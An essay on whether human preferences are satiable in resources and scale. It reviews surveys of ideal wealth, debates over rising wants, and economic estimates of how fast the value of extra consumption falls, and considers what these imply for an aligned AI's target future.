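# Are human preferences satiable in resources and scale? The evidence and what it implies for aligned AI

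## What does it mean for a preference to be satiable, and why does it matter?

A preference is satiable if a limited amount of resources can meet it fully or almost fully. Thirst and the wish for a warm house are both satiable. Economists have long asked whether the desire for income is satiable too. Philosophers now ask whether a civilisation could, in the long-term future, reach a point where it has enough resources for practical purposes.

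Whether preferences are satiable matters for AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want. If modest resources can fully satisfy people's preferences, such a system could succeed with a small fraction of the resources an advanced civilisation could reach, and many different futures would count as success. If more resources would always satisfy some preferences further, a future limited to that fraction would count as a near-total loss, however pleasant it was for the people living in it.

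In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they like, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. This future takes up only one solar system, while the universe that humanity could affect holds about 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars.

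Suppose someone could either have common-sense utopia for certain or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future that fills all those galaxies and a 90 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct in a few hundred years. A short companion piece, Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome post-AGI?*, poses roughly this choice (AGI is AI that matches people at nearly everything). It reports that its authors' intuitions strongly favour common-sense utopia, but argues that those intuitions are wrong.

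### Measuring value with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define how much better one future is than another. Future X is twice as good as future Y if a 50–50 gamble between X and extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain. The rule extends to other odds. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If a person is indifferent between Y for certain and a chance *p* of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, then Y is worth *p* to that person.

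So anyone who turns down the 10 per cent gamble values common-sense utopia at more than 0.1. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that, by common-sense intuition, no future is so good that a 0.1 per cent chance of it would justify a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction, if the alternative were guaranteed common-sense utopia. That intuition implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001, so its value could still be very low or close to 1.

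The scale works only for preferences that satisfy axioms set out by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The person must be able to rank any two prospects, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. For any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two must be equally good. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two prospects must not change how the person ranks them. People break these rules fairly often.

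The number may also not measure strength of preference alone, because choices between gambles reflect attitudes to risk as well. Someone might think a full universe is a million times better than common-sense utopia and still refuse the gamble because losing everything is frightening. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, a paper in decision analysis, sets out conditions under which a utility derived from risky choices can represent strength of preference alone. The key condition, roughly, is that how much better one outcome is than another if a coin lands heads must not depend on what happens if it lands tails. This is a demanding condition when tails means extinction. For an AI system acting on people's behalf under uncertainty, though, the combined figure is arguably the right one, since it determines which risks they would want the system to take.

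The date of the extinction also matters, because people may refuse a gamble that risks extinction soon simply because they do not want to die. If the extinction would come in a few hundred years, nobody alive today would die in it, so a refusal is better evidence of how they value the future itself.

### Four shapes of value

Some preferences have a peak, beyond which more is worse. Salt improves soup up to a point and then spoils it, and a person who thinks the Earth is crowded may think the same is true of population.

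With other things, each addition still helps, but by less than the last, and the total value never passes some limit. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes that near-duplicate experiences work this way. The first few of a kind add a good deal of value, later copies add less and less, and the total value of that kind approaches a maximum it never reaches.

The economist Frank Ramsey assumed that a whole nation's enjoyment has an upper limit. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a country should save, which depends on how enjoyment changes as capital grows. Enjoyment might stop rising at some finite amount of capital, approach a limit without reaching it, or increase to infinity. Ramsey dismissed the last possibility because he thought economic causes alone could never give more than a finite rate of enjoyment, and he called the upper limit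 "Bliss". In a table he offered purely as an illustration, a family has 5 units of utility with £500 a year, 6 with £1,000, 7 with £2,000, and 8 with £5,000, which is Bliss.

From £500 to £2,000, each doubling in that table adds exactly one unit. A logarithm behaves this way, and it has no upper bound even though it grows ever more slowly. Ramsey's numbers are bounded only because he made them stop rising at £5,000. Someone who saw only the middle of the table couldn't tell whether it came from a bounded curve or a logarithm, and evidence about real people usually covers only the middle of the range.

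The remaining shape is a straight line, which represents a preference that is linear in resources. For example, someone might think two equally happy planets are exactly twice as good as one, and a billion planets a billion times as good.

An example with invented numbers shows how far these shapes diverge. Suppose everyone is equally happy, value depends only on *N*, the number of people alive at any time, and each of the 10²² stars could host one common-sense utopia.

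| Shape | Formula for value | Common-sense utopia, if the best feasible future is 1 | Population that reaches half of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | highest at 100 billion people | 1 | under 100 billion |
| Ceiling | *N* / (*N* + 10 billion) | 0.91 | 10 billion |
| Logarithm | log₁₀(1 + *N*) | 0.33 | about 300,000 stars' worth |
| Linear | *N* | 10⁻²² | half of all the stars |

The person with logarithmic preferences has no ceiling, yet refuses the gamble at 10 per cent and would accept it at 50 per cent. So the lack of a ceiling is not enough to make someone risk the world for a small chance of a vast future, and how fast the curve flattens matters more. A bounded preference is satiable only if its ceiling is low enough to get near. If we replace the 10 billion in the ceiling formula with 10⁴⁰, value is still bounded, but it rises almost linearly over any population the stars could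 hold.

### Four objects of preference

The shape may depend on what a person wants. The value of a person's own consumption is usually assumed to flatten quickly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) takes this view and adds that altruistic preferences flatten more slowly, perhaps not at all. But it also points out that selfish preferences could be linear. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or might collect galaxies and value each new one as much as the last.

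The wish to be richer than other people is satiable for any one person, since whoever is already the richest has nobody left to overtake. But *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that if many people each want to be the richest, no quantity of resources will satisfy them all.

A person may also care about how many people exist. Someone who wants nothing more for themselves may still think a second planet of happy people would be good, or may see no point in it. And they may care about the state of the world as a whole, which includes the number of people but also knowledge, beauty, fairness, wild nature and the absence of cruelty.

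The same paper combines such wants in a simple formula, U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goods. The function f flattens out, while g is roughly a straight line. Economists call this quasilinear utility. A poor person with these preferences spends nearly everything on x. As they get richer, another pound spent on x adds almost no utility, and from some point on all new money goes to y. This happens even if their interest in y is weak. A page on the website If Anyone Builds It, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, makes the same point with oxygen. A diver short of air will fight for the surface, but nobody with enough air stockpiles canisters. If a person with that satiable want also has an insatiable wish to improve the world, their preferences as a whole are insatiable.

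This determines where the next unit of resources goes, but not how much a person would lose by going without it. If common-sense utopia gives someone 90 per cent of everything they could ever want, they may still have a use for every remaining star, but they would not risk much to get them.

However, that comfortable combination requires the insatiable part to be very weak. Suppose a second solar system full of happy people adds only one per cent as much value as the first. If each further one adds the same amount, 10²² of them add 10²⁰ times the value of the first. A linear concern too faint to notice in daily life would outweigh everything else at cosmic scale, unless it levelled off before then.

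### Wide and narrow targets

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it has more than half the value of the best feasible future, and near-best, or a "eutopia", if it has more than 90 per cent. They ask how likely such futures are if humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. Mostly-great futures are very unlikely on a fussy view, say under 1 per cent, and likely on an easygoing one.

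Satiability strongly affects the width. With the low ceiling in the table, any happy civilisation of more than 10 billion people is already mostly great. On the linear view, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. How resources are used also matters on the linear view, because the best use of a given stock of matter may yield far more value than almost any other. Someone with a low ceiling can make up for wasteful use with more resources, but this doesn't work for someone with linear preferences, because the best future already uses all of them.

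Much of the essay explains why a ceiling does not guarantee a wide target. If the ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe, including any alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small stretch, so the view behaves like a linear one. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how goods and bads combine. Suppose goods and bads have separate but equal ceilings, and common-sense utopia is more than halfway to the ceiling on goods. Then a civilisation across 10²² stars that puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use creates a star system's worth of bads. That is enough to bring the bads more than halfway to their ceiling, so the future is no longer mostly great. The easygoing version subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this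 implausible, because if a million galaxies of misery were balanced by just enough happiness elsewhere, adding a single common-sense utopia would make the future mostly great.

A future can also fall short of the best possible one for reasons other than size. If its value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, then a low score on any one of them makes the overall value low. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score on each is 0.5 and the average value of the future is about 0.03. So a person whose preferences are entirely satiable in resources could still place a high value on only a narrow range of futures.

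These arguments are about which moral views are plausible. What people actually want is a separate, empirical question. A preference that looks ethically indefensible may be extremely common, and an AI system aligned to people's actual preferences would inherit it.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) show what would follow if ordinary wants are satiable. They imagine giving 99.99 per cent of all resources to digital minds that benefit from them far more than humans do, and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may be over 90 per cent as desirable as humans keeping everything, because everyone would be so rich. This second figure is a conjecture, and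 it depends entirely on extra resources soon adding little to what people want. Someone whose wants were linear in human resources would find the split only 0.01 per cent as desirable as humans keeping everything.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys of stated ideals ask people how much they would have if they could have anything. They are the most direct evidence of where a person places a peak or a ceiling, and what people can afford does not distort the answers. But respondents give up nothing by answering, and their answers depend on what they can imagine a larger sum buying.

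Choices with real stakes are one source of evidence about preferences. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced in the blog post *Quote of the week* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that a person will typically not bet all their capital on a 50–50 chance of doubling it, and that a state will not risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. Both bets are fair, so a person with linear preferences would be indifferent to them. Refusing them shows that value rises less than proportionally with resources, but not how much less, or whether it has a ceiling. Choices are also evidence only about the amounts people have been able to choose between, which have so far been much smaller than the resources of a galaxy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the usual inference from behaviour to values, on the grounds that people reason with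 limited resources, hold values they cannot weigh against each other, and partly construct their preferences as they go.

Reported well-being, such as a rating of one's life from 0 to 10, can show whether people with more money are more satisfied. But ratings can't go above 10, which may explain some of any leveling off at higher incomes. People can also be satisfied and still want more. Many parents, for example, want another child even though they expect to be more tired and no happier.

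Only moral judgements about imagined cases reach the scales at which the shapes clearly differ, but these judgements are also the easiest evidence to doubt. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions straw polls in which people would not take a 50–50 chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Their refusal could reflect a ceiling on how much they value such a life, but people also just do not want to die. The paper adds that we may lack imagination. People often give nearly the same value to a small and a much larger instance of the same good, a pattern called scope insensitivity, so indifference to 10²² stars could mean that the extra stars add little, or only that nobody can picture them.

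## How much do people say they would want in an ideal life?

Economics textbooks commonly teach that people have unlimited wants and limited resources. To test whether wants are unlimited, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people in 33 countries how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life" (*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*). In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. But in every country some people chose the largest sum on offer, $100 billion.

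### The lottery question

The social psychologists Bain and Bongiorno ran two surveys. The first covered about 2,000 people in countries including the United States, France, China and Brazil, and the second covered nearly 6,000 people from a wider range of countries. The 42 samples average fewer than 200 people each, so the figures for single countries are rough.

People first imagined their ideal life, whether or not it was realistic, and considered how much money they wanted in it. They then chose one of eight imaginary lotteries, with prizes that rose tenfold from $10,000 to $100 billion, which at the time would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that the researchers used a lottery because people who pictured themselves earning the money might have asked for less to avoid long hours,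 risky investments or crime. The researchers also told everyone that the odds were the same for every prize, so nobody had to settle for a smaller one to improve their chances.

The answers had two peaks. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that few people chose the smallest prizes, many chose $1 million or $10 million, few chose $1 billion, and more chose $100 billion. In India and Russia, most people chose $1 million or less.

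Bain and Bongiorno counted everyone who chose $100 billion as having unlimited wants. Fewer than 25 per cent chose that amount overall, and the share ranged from 8 per cent in China to 39 per cent in Indonesia. It was 32 per cent in the United States and under 20 per cent in the United Kingdom.

People who chose $100 billion tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education and social class made no meaningful difference. The choice was more common in countries where people accept large inequalities of power and where group life matters more, but very few people made it in China, which has both features. A country's level of economic development did not predict the answers.

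### Would people really turn down more?

Taken literally, these choices are surprising even if people value each extra dollar less than the last. Someone whose enjoyment of money grows logarithmically still gains a little from every addition, so at equal odds they should choose $100 billion. So should anyone who would like to keep $10 million and give the rest away. Choosing the $10 million prize makes sense only if the extra money would be worthless or unwelcome.

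Someone who doesn't want $100 billion could still want more of the things that money buys. They might well be put off by the drawbacks of owning a fortune in today's world, such as having to worry about kidnappers, begging letters and what the money will do to their children. They might also think that nobody should be so rich.

People may also have picked the sum that would pay for the ideal life they had just imagined, rather than the prize they would most like to win. For example, someone who imagined a nice house and early retirement may have picked enough to cover both. That choice would show how much is enough for them, but not that they would turn down $100 million in favour of $10 million.

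The second peak is some evidence for this reading. If people's ceilings varied smoothly, the number of people choosing each prize should have kept falling above $1 billion. Nearly a quarter of people may really have a different kind of appetite, or some of them may have chosen the largest prize because it was free and the odds were the same for every prize.

The options were also very coarse. Someone whose ideal was $30 million had to choose between $10 million and $100 million. Even $100 billion is a finite sum, so choosing it shows that $10 billion would not have been enough, but not that the person's wants are unlimited.

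People also gave up nothing by asking for more, and some may have held back because they didn't want to seem greedy, perhaps even to themselves. A gamble would be more informative. Suppose people could choose between $10 million for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $100 billion, with nothing otherwise. Someone fully satisfied by $10 million should refuse the gamble at any chance short of certainty. Someone with logarithmic preferences and $100,000 in savings should accept it at any chance better than about one in three. If both named $10 million as their ideal, their answers to the lottery question would be the same.

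### Is $10 million modest?

The University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, a press release about the study, describes the typical ideal as relatively moderate, because the money has to last a lifetime. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* repeats the study's calculation that $1 million is $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78. That is moderate by the standards of a rich country, but $10 million over the same period is $250,000 a year, even if it earns no interest. The press release adds that the richest person's fortune, then over $200 billion, could give more than 200,000 people their ideal lives. This is true at $1 million each, but at $10 million each the fortune would be enough for 20,000 people.

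Giving $10 million to each of 8 billion people would take $80 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the world's households own today. The typical ideal is therefore very large by present standards. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would need over 150 years to grow a hundredfold.

That is tiny, though, compared with what an advanced civilisation could reach. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If wealth could grow in step with energy use, a small fraction of the Sun's output would be enough to give everyone $10 million, or even to give $100 billion to a quarter of humanity, which would take roughly 400,000 times today's household wealth. The calculation is crude, because energy cannot make more seafront in Monaco and part of what the rich buy today is the labour of poorer people. But it suggests that a single solar system could provide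 every sum in the survey, including the one that Bain and Bongiorno treat as unlimited. The resources of more distant stars would matter only to people who still wanted more after getting what they asked for.

### Do people want more once they have more?

Some economists replied that people always do. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, says these economists cited research by the economist Richard Easterlin, who used American opinion polls about "the good life". Interviewers handed people a card listing about two dozen items and asked which were part of the life they would like to have, and then which they already had.

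Easterlin (2003), in *Building a Better Theory of Well-Being*, counted ten expensive goods on the card, including a home, a car, a swimming pool and a holiday home. He compared the answers that people born in the same years gave in 1978 and 1994. Those aged 18 to 29 in 1978 owned 1.7 of the ten goods on average and wanted 4.4. Sixteen years later their generation owned 3.1 and wanted 5.6, so the gap had narrowed only from 2.7 goods to 2.5. The share who wanted a holiday home had risen from 26 to 47 per cent, although only 3 per cent had one.

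Easterlin also cites the sociologist Lee Rainwater, who found that the income Americans thought a family of four needed to "get along" rose in proportion to actual income over 36 years. An earlier analysis of a 14-year period had found that the needed income rose by only 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in actual income.

Easterlin (2001) argues in *Income and Happiness* that people judge their future by the wants they have now and don't foresee that these will grow. If he is right, surveys of ideal wealth have a serious weakness, because someone could sincerely believe that $10 million would be enough and find after a few years of having it that it wasn't.

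Easterlin concludes that wants adjust to circumstances much more for goods than for family life. Between 1978 and 1994, among people in the youngest group who wanted children, the average number they had rose from one to two, while the number they wanted barely changed, from 2.3 to 2.4. Most married people who did not have a happy marriage also still wanted one.

In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the same polls. They objected that Easterlin had analysed selected groups and had sometimes used education as a stand-in for income, even though people had reported their incomes. They used all 11,865 respondents and found that about a third had no unfulfilled economic wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

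A list of ten goods can make people look more satisfied than they are. Someone who owns the house, the pool and the holiday home on the list may now want a yacht, which isn't on it. Bain accepts that the list is too short but replies that this is equally a problem for Easterlin's findings. He adds that only about half of respondents said they wanted "a lot of money", or a job that paid much more than average. These answers don't depend on which goods were listed. But someone who doesn't want a lot of money may still want more than they have.

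Both sides could be right, because Bain and Bongiorno compare richer people with poorer people, while Easterlin follows generations over time. In *Aspirations, Attainments, and Satisfaction*, Plagnol and Easterlin (2008) found some support for both in nine of these polls, from 1978 to 2003. Better-educated people wanted slightly more goods than others but came closer to having all they wanted. Recent generations owned more at a given age than earlier ones had, but fell further short of what they wanted. So a person who is better off than their neighbours may be closer to satisfied, while wants rise across the whole society as it gets richer.

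It is less clear that owning more is what makes people want more. Easterlin reports his figures by generation, but rearranging them by age gives a different impression:

| Age | Owned, 1978 | Wanted, 1978 | Owned, 1994 | Wanted, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 1.7 | 4.4 | – | – |
| 30–44 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 45–59 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 60 and over | – | – | 3.2 | 5.0 |

In 1978, people aged 45 to 59 owned nearly twice as many of the goods as people in their twenties, but they wanted exactly the same number. By 1994, people wanted about one more good than people of the same age had wanted in 1978. This suggests that wants rose less from individuals' own purchases than from something that affected everyone, such as cheaper foreign travel, more advertising or the sight of richer neighbours. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the older people in 1978 had grown up in harder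 times and may have started adult life with fewer wants, then added to them as they bought things.

The 2022 survey is also some evidence that wants don't rise fully in proportion to income. If they did, people in rich countries should have chosen much larger prizes than people in poor ones, but Bain and Bongiorno found no such relation. The options were far enough apart to hide a doubling, but a tenfold difference would have been hard to miss. Most likely, people's idea of enough rises as the world around them gets richer, but more slowly than their incomes do. Even a slow rise might never stop, and nobody has data on people who have been able to meet every material want on such a list easily for generations.

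### Health, intelligence and a longer life

No amount of money can currently buy an extra century of good health, so someone might find $10 million ample and still want a lot that nobody can yet provide.

In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked people in a range of countries to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, intelligence and lifespan. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, and it rose only to 120 when people imagined a pill that would keep them young for ever. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which is clever but well short of genius. The researchers describe some cultures, including several in East Asia, as holistic, meaning that they emphasise contradiction, change and context. People in these cultures set lower ideals for themselves than people elsewhere did, but their ideals for society as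 a whole did not differ.

The answer about lifespan is the most striking because the typical person wanted only a few decades more than people often get already, even though years of healthy life seem to have as much room to grow as any other personal good. This suggests that few people value years of life linearly.

However, a person choosing a number at 40 is guessing what they will want at 120. They may imagine outliving everyone they love, even though other people could probably take the pill too. They may also think of 120 as very old, even for someone who has taken the pill. A healthy, youthful person of 119 could judge much better whether one more year was worth having, and would probably say that it was. If they gave the same answer every year, no lifespan would be long enough for them, whatever they had said at 40.

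### Money for other people

Bain and Bongiorno let people decide what an ideal life includes, so the sums people chose could cover good causes as well as houses. They also asked people what most important change they would make with the money. People who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to mention helping people or tackling social problems, but most of them would still have spent it on themselves, family and friends.

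The same people, though, ranked helping others no higher among their values than anyone else did. Perhaps they were looking for a respectable reason to want so much. But nobody can easily spend $100 billion on themselves, so even a weak interest in good causes could explain their answers.

Someone who chose $10 million instead of $100 billion passed up $99.99 billion they could have had for free, enough to give $1,000 each to almost 100 million poor people. Most people who made this choice were probably thinking about their own lives, as the question invited them to, rather than considering such gifts and deciding they were worth nothing. If so, the limits they named are limits on what they want for themselves.

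## How fast does the value of extra consumption fall?

If someone says that $10 million would pay for their ideal life, we still don't know how much less the tenth million is worth to them than the first. Economists have tried to measure this decline for decades, largely because governments need a figure for it. When a treasury compares a new road in a poor district with one in a rich district, or costs today with benefits to richer people in fifty years, it has to decide how much an extra pound is worth to each group.

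The usual measure is the elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), which is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by one per cent. The more careful estimates mostly lie between 0.7 and 3. The exact value matters because, under the standard formula, the value of consumption has a ceiling only if η is above 1.

### The formula and its ceiling

If η is the same at every level of consumption, economists write the value of consuming an amount c as

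u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

At η = 1 this formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm of c replaces it. In both cases, the value of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−η). An extra dollar is worth 1/10 as much to someone who lives on $200,000 a year as to someone who lives on $20,000 if η is 1, about 1/32 as much if η is 1.5, and 1/100 as much if η is 2.

Each doubling of consumption adds 2^(1−η) times as much value as the previous one. At η = 1 every doubling adds the same amount, as in the middle of Ramsey's table, and the total grows without limit. At η = 0.5 each doubling adds 41 per cent more than the last. At η = 2 each adds only half as much as the last, so the total gain always stays below twice what the first doubling added. There is a ceiling at any η above 1, because the additions shrink by a fixed proportion. In the formula, u is then negative and rises towards zero as consumption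 grows, which is not a problem because only differences in u matter.

A ceiling means some risks are not worth taking for any prize. At η = 2, a 50–50 chance of losing half your income for life or becoming infinitely rich is exactly as good as keeping what you have. At η = 1, the same risk is worth taking for any prize that more than doubles your income.

The ceiling can also be so far off that it makes no practical difference. Someone who lives on $50,000 a year would need $500,000 a year to get 90 per cent of the way from their present utility to the ceiling if η = 2, and $5 million if η = 1.5. If η = 1.1, they would need $500 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. So the difference between η = 1.1 and η = 2 matters more to whether people are satiable in practice than the difference between 0.9 and 1.1.

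### Happiness surveys

The most direct method is to ask people how happy they are and see how the answers rise with income. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, did this with six large surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 10 and adjusted for age, sex, education, marriage and employment. They then tried values of η from 0 to 3 to find the one whose curve best fitted the answers.

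The best-fitting value of η was 1.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. The six surveys covered many countries and languages, yet their separate estimates were close, ranging from 1.19 to 1.34. Four of the six were too imprecise to rule out η = 1 on their own.

Richer people might be happier for reasons other than money. Cheerful people may earn more, for instance. The German and British surveys interviewed the same people year after year, so Layard and colleagues could check whether a person's answers changed with their income. The answers did change with income, and the relationship had a similar shape but was weaker.

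People may also squeeze their answers together near the top of the scale. In an old experiment on the length of noises, people who had to use a scale from 1 to 7 gave ratings that flattened out for longer noises, while people who could use any number gave ratings roughly in proportion to the real length. If people rate their happiness in the same way, the curve will look more bent than it is. Layard and colleagues found signs of this, since people's answers varied less from year to year near the top of the scale than further down. Correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24, though the correction assumes that real feelings vary equally at every level.

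The bigger limitation is the range of incomes. Layard and colleagues left out the top and bottom 5 per cent of incomes, where they found no clear pattern. In four of the surveys, people reported only an income band, and everyone in the highest band was treated as earning one and a half times its lower limit. The 1.26 figure therefore describes the middle of the income distribution and provides little evidence about the rich.

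### Working hours

If extra consumption lost its value quickly, people should respond to higher pay by working much less. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) uses this idea to estimate how quickly the value falls. Suppose wages rise by 1 per cent. Each hour of work now buys 1 per cent more, which is a reason to work longer. But the worker can already consume 1 per cent more for the same hours, so anything extra is worth η per cent less to them. For someone who lives entirely on wages, the two effects cancel out at η = 1, so they work more if η is below 1 and less if it is above.

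In practice, hours fall only a little as wages rise, if they fall at all. Chetty took 33 sets of estimates from research on topics such as tax changes, lottery wins and long-run trends in working hours. They implied a mean η of 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78.

These figures are too low if spending makes work more bearable. A worker might keep working long hours if they can pay for a comfortable car and a cleaner, even if these would mean little to them in retirement. To see how large this effect could be, Chetty looked at people who lose their jobs. Their consumption drops by less than 10 per cent, and most of that drop seems to come from a lack of savings or insurance rather than from needing less. Even allowing for a 15 per cent drop, the mean rose only to 0.97. For η to be much above 2, people would have to cut their hours more sharply than in any of the 33 sets of estimates.

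The answer depends on what income people have besides wages. In the United States as a whole, income from capital is about half as large as income from work. If a household with that mix did not change its working hours at all when its wage changed, that would imply an η of 1.5 instead of 1.

People may also work for reasons other than their own consumption. A lawyer who no longer cares about a better car may work long hours to outrank colleagues, leave money to their children or fund a charity. Chetty's method would count all of this as a continuing desire to consume more. So the low estimates are better evidence that people keep wanting money than that they keep wanting things for themselves.

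### Saving, and the effect of publication bias

Someone for whom the value of extra consumption falls steeply will want to consume about the same amount every year, because they lose more in a lean year than they gain in a lavish one. A rise in interest rates will hardly persuade them to put off spending. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is the percentage by which people raise next year's consumption relative to this year's when the reward for waiting rises by one per cent. Under the standard formula, it equals 1/η.

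Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, gathered 2,735 estimates of this response from 169 published studies. For people who own assets, the average was 0.3 to 0.4 after he corrected for selective reporting, which implies an η of about 2.5 to 3.3. He concludes that values above 0.8 (an η below 1.25) are inconsistent with most of the evidence.

But in studies of whole economies the corrected response was zero, probably because many people ignore interest rates or cannot borrow and save as they would like. If the result instead reflected people's preferences, η would be infinite, and nobody would accept any dip in consumption for any later reward. The same problems probably affect the figures for asset holders too, which would make their η look higher than it is.

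Havranek corrected the estimates because researchers do not publish everything they find. A negative response to interest rates makes no sense in theory, so researchers who get one tend to suspect a mistake and try again. An estimate that is too high by the same amount seems plausible, so they publish it. Havranek found that this selective reporting had raised the average reported response by about 0.5. If the true response is 0.35, the published average will be 0.85, and η will appear to be 1.2 instead of almost 3.

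The same habit pushes estimates of η the other way in research on risk. Shares pay more than safe bonds on average, but they tend to fall in bad times, when people are already consuming less. Researchers infer how much investors dislike risk by comparing the extra return they demand with how closely their consumption follows the market. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies, all of which separated people's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time.

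An earlier version of their paper, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), gives uncorrected average estimates of risk aversion of 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. A negative estimate would mean that people enjoy risk, so researchers notice it at once, but there is no obvious upper limit. Imprecise studies produce estimates that are far too low or far too high, and if only the low ones go unreported, the average rises. The most precise estimates cluster around 1. After correction, the average was about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

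The corrections are uncertain. One technique gave 11 for finance, and another gave less than 1 for both fields. But together the two sets of corrections make the literatures' estimates diverge, with those from risk in economics falling towards 1 and those from saving rising towards 3. Elminejad and colleagues therefore warn that their average of 1 does not justify using a logarithm.

### Taxes, insurance and expert opinion

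Economists can also estimate η from income tax rates if they assume that the government wants everyone to give up the same amount of utility, a principle that goes back to John Stuart Mill. Under this principle, everyone should pay the same percentage if η is 1. If η is higher, the value of an extra pound falls faster as income rises, so the rich should pay a larger percentage. For example, when someone on £20,000 pays 10 per cent, someone on £80,000 should pay 10 per cent at η = 1, about 19 per cent at η = 1.5 and about 31 per cent at η = 2.

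*New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) applies this method to British income tax data going back to 1948. It also uses data on saving, insurance, and how demand for different goods changes with prices and incomes. Insurance is informative because someone who pays much more for cover than their average loss must value money far more when they are short of it. Groom and Maddison combined these results with an existing estimate from well-being data to get a central estimate of 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1.

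Each of these methods relies on a strong assumption. The tax method assumes that governments set rates to impose an equal sacrifice on everyone, but few politicians have ever calculated one, and rates also depend on who votes, who can avoid tax and how much ministers fear discouraging work. Groom and Maddison found no significant difference between their methods, which is somewhat reassuring, but with only five estimates they could have detected only a large difference.

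They wanted to improve the rule that the British Treasury uses to compare present costs with future benefits. This rule, known as the Ramsey rule, sets the yearly discount rate at δ + ηg, where g is the growth in consumption per person and δ covers impatience and similar reasons to favour the present. If people are richer in future, an extra pound will be worth less to them, and η determines how much less. The official guidance assumed that δ was 1.5 per cent, η was 1 and growth was 2 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 3.5 per cent. Changing η to 1.5 raises the rate to 4.5 per cent.

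In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues put such questions to over 200 experts on discounting. According to Groom and Maddison, the experts' mean η was 1.3 and their median was 1, so at least half chose a value of 1 or less, which puts no ceiling on utility. The survey isn't independent evidence about human wants, since the experts had read much of the same research and some of their answers were ethical judgements about how much weight the rich should get. Most experts also did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when recommending a discount rate.

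### Why small bets are misleading

The bets people refuse are a poor guide to how fast the value of extra money falls. Many people turn down a 50–50 chance to lose $100 or win $110, and textbooks often explain such refusals by saying that an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation leads to absurd conclusions.

If someone would refuse that bet however rich they were, and diminishing value is the only reason, then the $110 they could win must be worth less to them than the $100 they could lose. So a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. They would still refuse if they were $210 richer, so the value of a dollar must fall by at least another eleventh over the next $210, and so on. Once they are $2,100 richer, a dollar is worth at most 39 per cent of its original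 value, and once they are $10,500 richer, less than 1 per cent.

All the money in the world would then be worth no more to this person than $2,310 at today's value. Each dollar lost, by contrast, makes the next one more valuable. Rabin's own calculation is tighter than this rough one. Collins, who writes on behavioural economics, gives an example of its results: the person would have to refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 or win $1 billion, which hardly anybody would do.

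Gelman (2005) points out that the proof depends on the person refusing the small bet across a wide range of wealth. The conclusion doesn't follow for someone who refuses the bet when short of money but would accept it if rich. Yet rich people refuse such bets too. In one experiment Collins describes, the clients of a private bank had a median wealth of over $10 million, and 71 per cent of them turned down a small bet of this kind. A few hundred dollars is very unlikely to have made a noticeable difference to what they could consume.

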